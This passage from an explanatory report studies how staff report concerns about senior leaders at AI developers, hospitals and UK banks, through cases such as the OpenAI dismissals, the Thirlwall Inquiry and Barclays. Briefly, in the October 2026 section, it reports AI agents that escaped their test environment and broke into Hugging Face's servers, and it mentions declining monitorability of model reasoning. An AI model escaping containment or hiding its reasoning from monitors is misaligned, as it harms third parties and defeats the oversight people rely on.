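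Altman responded publicly within about a day of Piper's first article. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents from 2023 that contained the relevant powers and had Altman's signature. He may have signed them without taking in every clause, so the signature doesn't prove that he knew about the provision, but it does show that requiring his approval didn't prevent it. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises.

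A public story brought about in about a week a change that nobody seems to have achieved internally over several years. This is probably because the people with the strongest reason to complain had signed agreements giving up the right to do so. An internal complaint would also have gone to the human resources and legal staff who administered those agreements.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six of the 13 did not give their names. They asked AI companies to:

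- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop using equity to punish it;
- create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organization;
- support a culture in which staff may criticize the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- refrain from retaliating against people who go public after other routes have failed.

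OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and that it agreed rigorous debate was important. The signatories had asked for an anonymous channel that reached directors and outsiders directly, but under the policy OpenAI published in 2026, Compliance still decides whether a safety concern goes to the board.

Other companies responded to the controversy. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes that Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024.

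### The executive who opposed a product launch

Ryan Beiermeister was the OpenAI vice president who led the team that writes the rules for using the company's products. In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that she had opposed a planned "adult mode", which would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. She had told colleagues that OpenAI's defenses against child-exploitation material weren't good enough and that the company could not reliably keep adult content away from teenagers.

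She raised her disagreement about a launch with colleagues during the company's ordinary work. OpenAI's reporting policy, dated the same month as her dismissal, recommends that staff start this way. Nothing in the *Journal*'s report suggests that she made a formal complaint or went to a director.

OpenAI fired her in early January 2026 after a leave of absence. It told her she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said publicly that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised while working there.

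The timing is weak evidence of retaliation. Somebody who writes usage rules will often oppose something a company is about to launch, so almost any dismissal would come soon after a disagreement. But an allegation of discrimination is hard for outsiders to check, because the company has to keep the complainant's identity and the evidence confidential. The company could have issued the same statement whether it had a good reason to dismiss her or was looking for an excuse.

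### The dismissals of October 2026

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two matters they had worked on are central to the dispute.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also took part in the investigation.

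The other matter was monitorability, or how easily people can detect a model's bad behavior by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. Korbak had investigated why it dropped in OpenAI's Astra models. Balesni was working with other developers on a commitment to stop it from getting worse.

In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, published on 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information about models that are harder to monitor to the news site *The Information*, and say its article harmed their own work. Each of them has also said publicly what reason OpenAI gave for firing them, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026).

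| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for such an investigation |
| Wang | She opened an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the mistake within minutes |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | Board members and senior executives knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |

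OpenAI has published much less detail. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

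The two accounts overlap more than the public argument suggests. The researchers agree that Korbak and Balesni spoke extensively to outsiders and that Wang opened the email, but they dispute whether this broke any rule. Their wording is fairly cautious. They say they don't "believe" that they went beyond their jobs, and that Korbak "made every effort" to follow policies that were changing at the time. In those circumstances, an employee could break a rule in good faith and his employer could then honestly lose confidence in him.

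The phrase "clear policies" is harder to reconcile with the researchers' claim that OpenAI was developing its policies during the investigation. It would help to know what the written rules said in August and September, and whether colleagues who shared similar material kept their jobs. OpenAI has released neither the rules nor that information, perhaps partly to protect the privacy of the people involved. Even with access to the documents, a court can find it difficult to establish why an employer dismissed someone.

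None of the three says they had filed a complaint about a leader before being dismissed, so the case offers little evidence about OpenAI's hotline or its procedure for safety concerns. According to the letter, though, Balesni checked with his managers throughout and discussed the cross-company work with directors and top executives, whom he understood to be supportive. If that is accurate, informal support from senior people did not protect him.

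The researchers sent their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They had already lost their jobs, and they asked OpenAI to change how it treats the people who remained, including by setting out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations. They also mentioned rumors about a shared board-level memo, an allegation they say OpenAI never put to them.

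Whatever OpenAI's motive was, the dismissals probably made other employees more reluctant to speak. The rule from the first section depends on the risk of punishment as the employee sees it. Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason verbally, not in writing, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. A colleague who hears this and doesn't know which rule he broke can't tell how to avoid the same treatment. Specific reasons would have helped, even if they were unflattering to the researchers, because staff could have seen that ordinary safety work was still permitted.

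Koch and his co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers, see a contradiction in OpenAI's conduct. On 12 September, Altman said that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea. At the end of the month, Brockman signed a White House accord that commits companies to working with an independent evaluator or auditor, and the dismissals came two days later. These actions don't necessarily conflict, because a company can offer evaluators wide access and still require staff to follow a procedure when they share information, as long as the procedure is clear before anyone is punished for ignoring it.

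### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

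He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in oversight.

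Mills mentions no internal complaint before the resignation, and it is unclear what Coxon could have put in one. Anthropic's anonymous channel is for reporting breaches of its safety commitments, and he wasn't alleging one. He objected to a strategy that the company's leaders had chosen openly. Feedback on a draft Risk Report would not have covered his objection either, because it concerns the risks of particular models, not whether the company should be in the race.

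Coxon's colleagues and managers didn't dispute the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), and published a plan to continue building AI.

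Hubinger was still an employee, so his reply is some evidence that staff at Anthropic can discuss extinction risk in public. It is weaker evidence that they can safely accuse a leader of wrongdoing, such as hiding a failed test, because Hubinger agreed with Amodei on the main point and wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

The case also shows a limit of internal channels. The chief executive already knew about the concern and shared much of it, so another report to him would almost certainly not have changed the decision. Only a body with power over the company's strategy, such as the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust or a government, could have acted. Going public drew wide attention to Coxon. By paddo's count, the thread had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as the posts in which Jan Leike, who co-led an alignment team at OpenAI, resigned in 2024. New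 York City's council speaker then asked Coxon to testify on 5 October as the council considered AI safety bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

Mrinank Sharma, another Anthropic researcher, had left more quietly that February. He published his farewell letter to his colleagues in *Why I Left Anthropic*. He praised their willingness to make difficult decisions but wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most. He accused nobody of a specific failure, so readers can't tell whether he had raised one internally or simply wanted to do something else.

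### Cases at other developers

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote a paper with colleagues about the risks of large language models. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She objected, set conditions for staying, and criticized the company in an email to an internal group. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, Google's research chief, said the paper ignored relevant research and did not meet the company's standard for publication.

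Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, then searched her work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, including by moving confidential documents out of the company.

Mitchell, Aschenbrenner, Korbak and Balesni were all dismissed, according to their employers, over their handling of information. Someone who challenges a leader usually needs documents to be believed, and safety researchers often need to consult outsiders. Collecting documents and consulting outsiders can both break confidentiality rules that a company has good reasons to maintain. A company that wants to retaliate can therefore often cite a real violation, and even a company acting in good faith will look as though it is retaliating. Sutskever also collected screenshots, but he was a director and gave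 them only to other directors.

The Future of Life Institute lists further cases up to November 2025. Few concern AI safety, but several show what happened after someone complained about a superior:

- William Huesman, a former director at Google Cloud, says in a lawsuit that he reported repeated misconduct by his supervisor, including intoxication at work. He says the supervisor then marginalized and blacklisted him until he resigned in February 2024. Google had not commented on the lawsuit when the institute compiled its list.
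- An Alibaba employee accused her manager and a client of sexual assault in 2021. She went public after the company ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba fired the manager, and three months later it fired her too, for spreading false information and harming its reputation. It also dismissed ten employees who had publicized the case internally.
- Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a critical book about the company. A British member of parliament said that she faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke an order against disparaging Meta. Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily.

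The Alibaba employee first reported the matter internally and got no response until the accusation spread. The details of that case are unusually clear because so many people saw what happened, whereas Huesman's claims come from one side of an employment lawsuit.

At xAI, staff seem to have gone straight to a reporter. In July 2025 anonymous insiders gave *Business Insider* documents about a project that asked more than 200 employees to record their faces to help train the company's model. The employees were worried about consent forms that gave xAI permanent rights to the recordings. The Future of Life Institute found no public response from xAI by late 2025. It isn't publicly known whether anyone complained internally first or whether the leak led to changes.

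The institute found no public record of retaliation or leaks at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai. Staff there may have had little to complain about, but they may equally be afraid to complain, or the press may be unable to report such cases.

AIWI ran a campaign asking one company's staff whether they wanted better internal reporting channels. According to Transformer, the company responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

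## Do hospital reporting systems catch problems with senior staff?

For decades, hospitals have asked staff to report safety problems. Outsiders can check how well this works by looking for harm in patients' records and counting how much of it staff reported. Nobody has done anything similar for AI developers. Hospitals also employ people whom others are afraid to challenge, such as surgeons who bring in a lot of income and executives who control careers.

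### How an incident report works

A nurse who notices that a patient received the wrong dose fills in an electronic form. She records what happened, where and when, how badly it hurt the patient, and what she thinks contributed. A ward manager or safety team then sorts the reports by urgency. They investigate the serious cases to find out what made the mistake likely, and may change a procedure or a label. Someone should then tell the nurse what came of her report, but hospitals often skip this step.

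Hazards that persist go onto a risk register, which lists each hazard with a score. English hospitals usually calculate the score by rating likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. According to an opening statement at the Thirlwall Inquiry (2024), the public inquiry into events at the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England, each ward there had a register and each division had another above it. Any risk scoring above 16 went to senior level and onto the executives' register.

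On that scale, a drug mix-up that is likely (4) and could kill someone (5) scores 20 and reaches the executives. A suspicion about a colleague is much harder to score, because nobody knows how likely it is to be true. A concern about an executive has a further problem, because it can go no higher than the executives' own register.

The people who designed hospital reporting systems had honest errors in mind. *Has the NHS "Just Culture" Pendulum Swung Too Far?* (2026), an article by the law firm Bevan Brittan, explains their reasoning. Harm to patients usually comes from a mixture of weak procedures, pressure, poor communication and human error, and staff are less likely to report an honest mistake if they expect to be punished for it. The National Health Service (NHS) therefore adopted a "just culture", in which investigators look first for problems in the system rather than for someone to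 blame.

A "no blame" approach makes sense for most incidents, but it can leave people unprepared for the rare case when one person is the problem. An expert witness at the Thirlwall Inquiry (2024) discussed the danger of failing to recognize that such "bad apples" exist. According to Lowden's *Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026), Lady Justice Thirlwall, who led the inquiry, listed in her findings the "no blame" culture among the NHS's wider failings. Bevan Brittan argues that some hospitals misunderstood the idea, which never excused reckless conduct or failures of leadership.

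Copying hospital incident reporting would give an AI developer a good way to find out why a safety test failed, but it would help much less if the chief executive hid the result.

### How much harm staff report

Classen and colleagues (2011) reviewed the records of 795 patients at three large US hospitals with established safety programs. Their reviewers searched for "triggers", clues such as an order for a drug that reverses an overdose, then read further to see whether the treatment had harmed the patient. Using this and two other methods, the researchers found 393 harmful events, of which staff had voluntarily reported four.

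The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has twice made a similar comparison for patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers older people. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) found that hospitals had missed half of these events. A companion memo compares this with the 2012 finding that they had missed 86%.

| Comparison | What counted as captured | Share of harmful events captured |
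|---|---|---|
| Classen and colleagues, 2011 | A voluntary report by staff | 1% |
| HHS OIG, 2012 | An incident report | 14% |
| HHS OIG, 2025 | An entry in any incident reporting or surveillance system | 35% to 51% |

Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the inspector general asked hospitals about events from October 2018 and received answers on 266 of them. Hospitals had missed 49%, and the inspector general could not tell for another 16%, which is why the last row gives a range. The improvement since 2012 is probably smaller than it looks, because the later figure also includes events that hospitals found without a staff report.

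According to the hospitals, most of the missing reports had little to do with fear. They said that staff did not think the event counted as harm in 46% of the missed cases, and that the hospital did not normally record that kind of event in another 18%. Hospitals answering a government inspector may have preferred these explanations to admitting that staff were afraid, but narrow definitions clearly matter. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, also suggests confusion over what to report as a reason for the 2012 result. It notes that staff had not voluntarily reported any of the "never events", mistakes so serious that they should never happen.

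The engineer from the opening example could have the same difficulty. If her company's policy refers to violations and misconduct, she may not see a release after a failed test as something to report. A company could fix this fairly easily by listing the events staff should report, including any release that overrides a failed test.

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) found that hospitals investigated few of the patient harm events that their reporting systems captured, and improved safety after even fewer. According to the office's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, hospitals were required to report 15 of 94 captured events to federal or state authorities, but reported only five of those 15. Fifteen is a small number, but the result suggests that a duty to notify an outside body may achieve little if nobody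 checks compliance.

### Who reports, and what a good manager changes

Milch and colleagues (2006) analyzed 92,547 incident reports from 26 US hospitals and found that nurses wrote nearly half of them and doctors less than 2%. Nurses see more incidents because they spend more time with patients, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Doctors may think of the forms as nurses' work or prefer to settle problems among themselves. A hospital can therefore receive many reports but almost none from its most senior clinicians, who may be the only people able to judge a colleague's decisions.

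The person in charge of a ward also affects how much its staff report. Amy Edmondson (1996) compared eight nursing units in two hospitals and found that the better-led ones had higher recorded rates of medication errors, the opposite of what she had expected. She suspected that nurses in those units were more willing to admit and discuss mistakes. A research assistant who did not know the error rates then observed the units and interviewed staff, and his account fitted this explanation. Nurses in some units talked freely about errors, while others said their manager would make them suffer for one.

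Edmondson studied only eight units and could not count errors that everybody had concealed. Still, her result makes it risky to read a low number of reports as a sign of safety, especially when the reports would be about a leader. The leader whom staff fear is also the person who would look good if nobody reported anything.

### Vanderbilt's system for reporting doctors

Some hospitals have built separate systems for the conduct of powerful clinicians. The best-known one is the Co-Worker Observation Reporting System at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. It works roughly as follows:

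1. A member of staff describes what a doctor did, such as mocking a nurse who asked a safety question, in the hospital's electronic reporting system.
2. Trained staff screen the report. If it contains an allegation that requires a formal investigation, such as assault or sexual harassment, they send it to the people who carry those out.
3. Otherwise, a trained colleague of similar standing has a private conversation with the doctor. The colleague does not investigate or decide who was right, but says how a co-worker saw the event and asks the doctor to reflect on it.
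4. The hospital keeps a count of the reports. If a pattern forms, a colleague shows the doctor how that record compares with other doctors' records.
5. If the reports continue, the doctor's superior steps in with a plan for improvement, and discipline can follow.

*The politics and ethics of hospital infection prevention and control* describes this combination of informal conversation and staged escalation as promising, and adds that the first conversation is apparently enough in most cases.

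The system lowers the reporter's risk of punishment (r in the first section's rule) because she doesn't have to confront the doctor, and because the first response isn't punitive, which gives the doctor less reason to try to identify her. It also raises the chance that something happens (p), since nearly every report leads at least to a conversation.

Hospital staff do use reporting systems to report people above them. Vanderbilt's system received 590 reports in 16 months. *Co-worker unprofessional behaviour and patient safety risks* summarizes an analysis of a random sample of 120. Nurses wrote 70% of those reports, and 52% were about staff physicians, more than any other group. Most (60%) described disrespectful or offensive communication.

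Webb and colleagues (2016) studied the first three years. About 3% of the medical staff developed a pattern of reports, and 71% of those who received an intervention for a pattern had no further reports during the next year. That result is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group. The hospital chose these people because they had been reported unusually often, and some would have been reported less the next year anyway. Some co-workers may also have stopped reporting, which would look the same in the data as better behavior.

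The reports seem to identify problems that matter to patients. A study of 13,653 patients and 202 surgeons found that patients had more complications if co-workers had reported their surgeon more often. This may be because rude surgeons discourage colleagues from pointing out mistakes, or because the same surgeons are careless in several ways.

*Physician Specialty Differences in Unprofessional Behaviors Observed and Reported by Coworkers*, a much larger study, covers 35,120 US physicians, 9.1% of whom had at least one report from a coworker. Surgeons were the most likely to have one, and doctors who treat children the least likely. But these are all clinicians with peers and a superior who can discipline them.

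### Ethos in Australia

St Vincent's Health Australia, a hospital group, introduced a similar program called Ethos at eight hospitals between mid-2017 and early 2020. Ethos trained all staff to speak up and gave them an online form for praise or criticism of co-workers, which they could submit anonymously. A team triaged the messages, then line managers passed on the praise and trained peers passed on the criticism in confidential conversations. *Middle manager responses to hospital co-workers’ unprofessional behaviours* explains that Ethos was for low-level problems such as intimidation and offensive jokes, and that serious complaints went to human resources.

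Urwin, Pavithra and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital staff reports of coworker positive and unprofessional behaviours across eight hospitals*, analyzed all the messages from 2017 to 2020. *Evaluation of a culture change program to reduce unprofessional behaviours* gives their total as 2,504, of which 52.3% (about 1,310) were critical. The messages came from eight hospitals, although some joined late.

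Staff sent few critical messages compared with how often they experienced bad behavior. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) surveyed staff at seven of the group's hospitals and received 5,178 valid responses. Of the respondents, 2,009 said they experienced incivility or bullying at least weekly, which adds up to more than 100,000 occasions a year. Even if staff had sent every critical message in a single year, they would have reported little more than 1% of those occasions.

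This comparison is rough because many of the occasions were probably too minor to report, and Ethos asked staff to use the form only if they could not speak up at the time or talk to a supervisor. It still suggests that anonymity and a gentle response are not enough to get most people to report. If most people don't report, the messages can have had only a limited direct effect on behavior, although the training may also have had an effect.

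Nurses sent the most messages, 20.1 per 100 nurses. Doctors were the most frequent subjects, with 19.5 messages per 100 doctors, including praise. Non-clinical staff sent and received the fewest. Executives without a clinical job presumably fall into this group, along with clerks and cleaners, so we can learn almost nothing from the published rates about whether anyone used Ethos to report an executive.

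The peers who delivered the criticism had trouble finding a convenient time and place to meet, and some found the conversations hard. Having such a conversation with a chief executive would presumably be even harder.

### Johns Hopkins and its "untouchables"

Dixon-Woods and colleagues (2019) describe how Johns Hopkins Medicine in Baltimore tried to address the problem of powerful people whom nobody felt able to report. In 2014, researchers held confidential interviews with 20 senior leaders and 47 frontline staff. The hospital's policies encouraged people to speak up, but staff described widespread fear and a belief that speaking up was futile. Some thought certain senior people were effectively untouchable.

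The hospital then shared these findings with its staff, set up a more formal and coordinated way to deal with disruptive behavior, trained leaders to invite concerns, and taught people to handle difficult conversations. Without coordination, a complaint to one department and another to human resources can each look minor.

The study is much better as a description of what the hospital did than as evidence of what changed, because it has no comparison hospital and can't establish that more staff reported powerful people afterwards. The interviews are probably the most useful part for an AI developer. Outsiders who interview staff confidentially can find out whom they are afraid of without asking anyone to make a formal accusation. Leaders at Johns Hopkins wanted to know this, but a chief executive who is the problem has little reason to commission the interviews, so the board would have to.

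### Incident reports as weapons

Staff sometimes use incident reports against one another. In English hospitals, people speak of "Datixing" a colleague, after Datix, a common reporting program. Feeser and colleagues (2021) found a similar expression among US emergency staff and used it in the title of their study of punitive reporting, "I've Been PSN-ed!"

Cooper and colleagues (2017) read 2,148 incident reports from family doctors' practices in England and Wales. Of these, 45% blamed an individual. The writer blamed somebody else in 36% of reports and accepted responsibility in 2%. These figures show that people write about other people's faults even in a system meant for learning. They don't show how many of the reports, if any, were malicious, since an accurate report of a colleague's mistake also assigns blame.

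The Vanderbilt and Ethos systems start with an informal conversation, so somebody who invents an accusation to hurt a rival achieves very little, at least the first time. But a conversation would be far too weak a response to a grave allegation, so both systems send those to a formal investigation, where a false report can do real damage.

Managers can also use a disciplinary system against the person who raised the concern. The General Medical Council (GMC) licenses doctors in the UK and can end their careers. *GMC referral 'must never be used as a weapon', says regulator* (Lowden, 2026) reports the Thirlwall Inquiry's finding that doctors at the Countess of Chester Hospital who raised concerns had been threatened with referral to the GMC. The GMC called this "deeply concerning" and had warned against the practice before. AI researchers have no licensing body, but managers can use an accusation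 of mishandling confidential information in the same way.

### The Countess of Chester Hospital

In 2015 and 2016 an unusual number of babies died in the hospital's neonatal unit. The unit's consultants, or senior pediatricians, came to suspect that a nurse, Lucy Letby, was harming babies. Juries later convicted her of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others. Her lawyers dispute the convictions, and the Criminal Cases Review Commission is considering whether she should be allowed to appeal.

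How executives treated the consultants is a separate question from whether the convictions are sound. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026) notes that Thirlwall did not examine the convictions. She criticized the hospital for failing to act on a suspicion, and hospitals have to act on suspicions before anyone knows whether they are true. According to Patient Safety Learning, she said this finding would stand whatever happened to the convictions.

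The main events were these:

- **June and July 2016.** Tony Chambers, the chief executive, learned on 29 June that consultants suspected deliberate harm, according to his own account to the BBC. The hospital moved Letby to an office job in July.
- **September 2016.** The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health reviewed the unit at the hospital's invitation. Letby filed a grievance, a formal employment complaint, about her removal.
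- **Late 2016.** An external review could not explain four of the cases and suggested that a forensic review might help, according to HSJ, a health service magazine. In December the hospital upheld Letby's grievance.
- **January 2017.** Chambers told the consultants to apologize to her.
- **May 2017.** The board's view that it did not need the police finally changed.

Jersey Evening Post's *Doctor told to apologise after Lucy Letby ‘murderer’ claim, inquiry told* reports that seven consultants signed a joint letter of apology after Chambers told them they had "upset" the nurse. He also asked them to attend mediation with her.

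Chambers disputes part of this account. In written answers to HSJ, he denied saying that Letby had done nothing wrong. He said he had been quoting her father, and had told the family that upholding a grievance was not the same as exonerating her. According to his notes, one of the consultants thanked the board at the January meeting. Lawyers for the senior managers told the Thirlwall Inquiry (2025) that their clients accepted the relationship with the consultants had broken down, and the medical director called this one of the greatest regrets of his career.

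Thirlwall's findings in September 2026 strongly criticized the executives. She found repeated failures to refer the concerns to the police and described "an exercise in spin" to avoid doing so. *Response to the publication of the Thirlwall Inquiry report* (Taylor, 2026) quotes the head of England's health safety investigation body as saying that staff had feared repercussions and disciplinary action for raising concerns.

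The consultants were better protected than most people who report concerns. They were senior, they had medical expertise that the executives mostly lacked, and several of them agreed with one another. The hospital still demanded apologies from them. The grievance process probably made this easier, because it replaced the urgent question of whether babies were safe with the question of whether the doctors had been fair to a colleague. A nurse is entitled to complain about being moved, whether or not she has done anything wrong. But the hospital should not have let the same executives handle her complaint and the doctors' concern, or let the outcome of one influence the other.

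Improving the text of the hospital's whistleblowing policy would not have helped much. An employment barrister who gave evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry wrote that the policy was standard and "says all the right things". English hospitals now have speak-up guardians, named people whom staff can approach with a concern, but the guardians too depend on executives and directors to act.

### What the board did

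The consultants' concerns did reach the board. At an extraordinary meeting in July 2016, directors knew of the suspicion and accepted the executives' plan, which did not include calling the police. Ham (2026), who has sat on several NHS boards, thinks in *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* that the inquiry was too lenient with the board, because NHS rules make boards ultimately responsible for failures in care.

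One non-executive director objected that Letby would be a risk to patients even under supervision. He raised this with the nursing director and the chair, but the other directors supported the chair's view that the executives had done enough. Ham points out that NHS non-executives typically work three or four days a month, often have no clinical training, and rely on executives for information and advice.

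Sir Duncan Nichol, who chaired the board, later told the inquiry that Chambers's conduct did not reach the threshold for failing the NHS's "fit and proper person" test for directors, according to Patient Safety Learning. He may be right, in which case the test is not much use for judging how an executive has treated people who raise concerns.

This suggests that a direct line to the board would not be enough to solve the problem at AI developers. It would get the engineer's report to the directors, which OpenAI's procedure doesn't guarantee. But if part-time directors then ask the chief executive whether the failed test matters, they may well accept his answer. They need an expert of their own, as the Countess board arguably needed a pediatrician from another hospital with the authority to tell it to call the police.

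### Reporting someone who has no peers

Under Vanderbilt's method, a peer speaks to the surgeon first, and someone more powerful takes over if that fails. A chief executive has no peers inside the company. The chair of the board could have the first conversation, but the chief executive would then learn that someone had complained and could probably guess who. A report about a hidden test is also likely to be the only one of its kind, so waiting for a pattern would delay action until after the release.

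The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 45* recommends a more useful model, a one-page protocol for suspicions that a health professional has deliberately harmed a patient. Managers would have to act immediately on any concern raised in good faith, even if they did not believe it and the person who raised it was unsure. They could decline to act only if the concern was obviously irrational or malicious, and they would have to record why they thought so. The first step would usually be to move the suspected person away from patients during the investigation.

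For the engineer's report, the equivalent would be to delay the release for a few days while an independent expert looked at the test. The company would not have to suspend the chief executive or decide whether he had lied. If he had honestly judged the test to be poor, the expert could agree with him and let the release proceed.

One objection is that any employee could then hold up a product by filing a report. Delays can be very expensive, and some staff oppose releases on principle. The company could limit the rule to specific events, such as a failed test that the release decision did not address, and cap the length of the delay. A few false alarms would still be likely. Whether the rule is worthwhile despite them depends on how dangerous the models are, which the hospital evidence can't establish. NHS England has until March 2027 to produce its protocol, so nobody yet knows how often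 people will misuse it.

Record review is easier to apply to AI developers, and it doesn't require staff to risk accusing a superior. Reviewers in Classen's study found 354 of the 393 harmful events by reading the records. A reviewer who answers to the board could similarly pick past releases at random and compare the original test results with what the directors had seen. Any failed test missing from the directors' papers would need an explanation, and the review would also show how many such cases staff had reported. The reviewer would need direct access to the original results, because a chief executive who could edit the records could hide a test from the reviewer as well.

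## What did banking rules change for reports against senior managers?

The UK's financial regulators can fine a bank's chief executive personally for mishandling a report, which is a stronger sanction than the NHS's test for directors allows. They fined Jes Staley of Barclays in 2018. His case is unusually well documented because regulators in two countries published their findings.

### How the UK rules work

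The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises whether banks and insurers are sound. Both wrote whistleblowing rules after a parliamentary commission recommended in 2013 that banks let staff raise concerns internally and make a senior person responsible for the arrangements. The FCA's *Whistleblowing in deposit-takers, PRA-designated investment firms and insurers* (2015) applies to deposit-takers with assets of at least £250 million, major investment firms and insurers. Such a firm must:

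- accept reports of every type from anyone, including anonymous ones;
- assess each report, escalate it where appropriate and record the outcome;
- take reasonable measures to prevent retaliation;
- tell its UK staff that they can go to either regulator at any stage, without reporting internally first;
- state in any settlement agreement that the worker can still make disclosures that the law protects;
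- give its board a report on whistleblowing at least once a year, which the regulators can ask to see;
- tell the FCA if it loses an employment tribunal case to someone it punished for reporting.

The FCA defines a reportable concern broadly, to include breaches of the law and of the firm's own policies as well as behavior likely to harm the firm's reputation or finances. The engineer from the opening example could probably make a report under this definition even if her chief executive had released the model openly and broken no rule.

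Each firm must also appoint a whistleblowers' champion, who should normally be a non-executive director. The champion is responsible for the "integrity, independence and effectiveness" of the firm's whistleblowing arrangements, including those that protect people from retaliation. According to the FCA's *SYSC 18.4 The whistleblowers’ champion*, the champion should have enough authority and independence to do this, and access to independent legal advice.

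The champion role took effect on 7 March 2016, together with the Senior Managers Regime. Under this regime, regulators approve the people who hold a bank's most important jobs, and each of them is personally answerable for how they do the job. They must act with due skill, care and diligence, and the regulators expect more of a chief executive than of other staff. The regulators can fine a chief executive who falls short, starting from a figure of up to 40% of their annual income from the job. A chief executive whom the regulators judge unfit for the role can lose it.

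The champion is also a senior manager, so a director who neglects the role takes a personal risk. An AI developer could appoint its own champion, but no regulator approves its directors or chief executive, so that champion would answer only to the rest of the board.

### What the FCA left out

The FCA originally proposed that staff should be able to approach champions directly, which would have given every bank employee a named director to contact about the chief executive. Of the 44 respondents who commented on the champion's role, 28 supported it and five opposed it, but several thought that direct approaches were unrealistic in a large firm and could cause conflicts of interest.

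The FCA then removed the proposal. A champion doesn't need to handle reports day to day, but must "consider an appropriate course of action" if an employee contacts them anyway. The champion therefore oversees a system that other people run, and those people usually work for the chief executive.

The FCA also dropped a reference to monitoring whether people suffered after they reported. Eight respondents had worried that it would be open-ended and could reveal who had reported. The worry has some basis, but one bank later chose to check employment records for 12 to 18 months after each investigation, so monitoring is practical when the bank knows who reported. It can't work for anonymous reports, because nobody knows whose records to check.

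### The letters about Jes Staley

Staley became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2018) reports that on 21 June 2016 a board member received a letter from "John Q. Public", who claimed to represent a long-term shareholder. The writer criticized the hiring of a senior executive and asked what Staley had known about personal allegations against that executive at a previous employer. The compliance department received the letter the same day and opened a whistleblowing case. On 24 June a Barclays office in New York received another anonymous letter with similar concerns, from people who said they were employees.

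By 23 June Staley had a copy of the shareholder letter. He addressed the board about it at the request of colleagues. He also emailed a copy to one friend outside the bank and discussed it with another. He thought the author was someone from his previous employer acting maliciously, although he believed some of the older allegations against the executive were true.

| Date in 2016 | What happened |
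|---|---|
| 28 June | Staley asks the bank's security team to identify the author of the shareholder letter |
| 29 June | Senior colleagues, including from compliance, advise him not to. He accepts this, and the security team stops |
| 5 July | He receives the whistleblowers' champion's monthly report, which summarizes the cases about the two letters |
| 8 July | Compliance tells him that the allegations look unsubstantiated, and that it would not try to identify an author in these circumstances |
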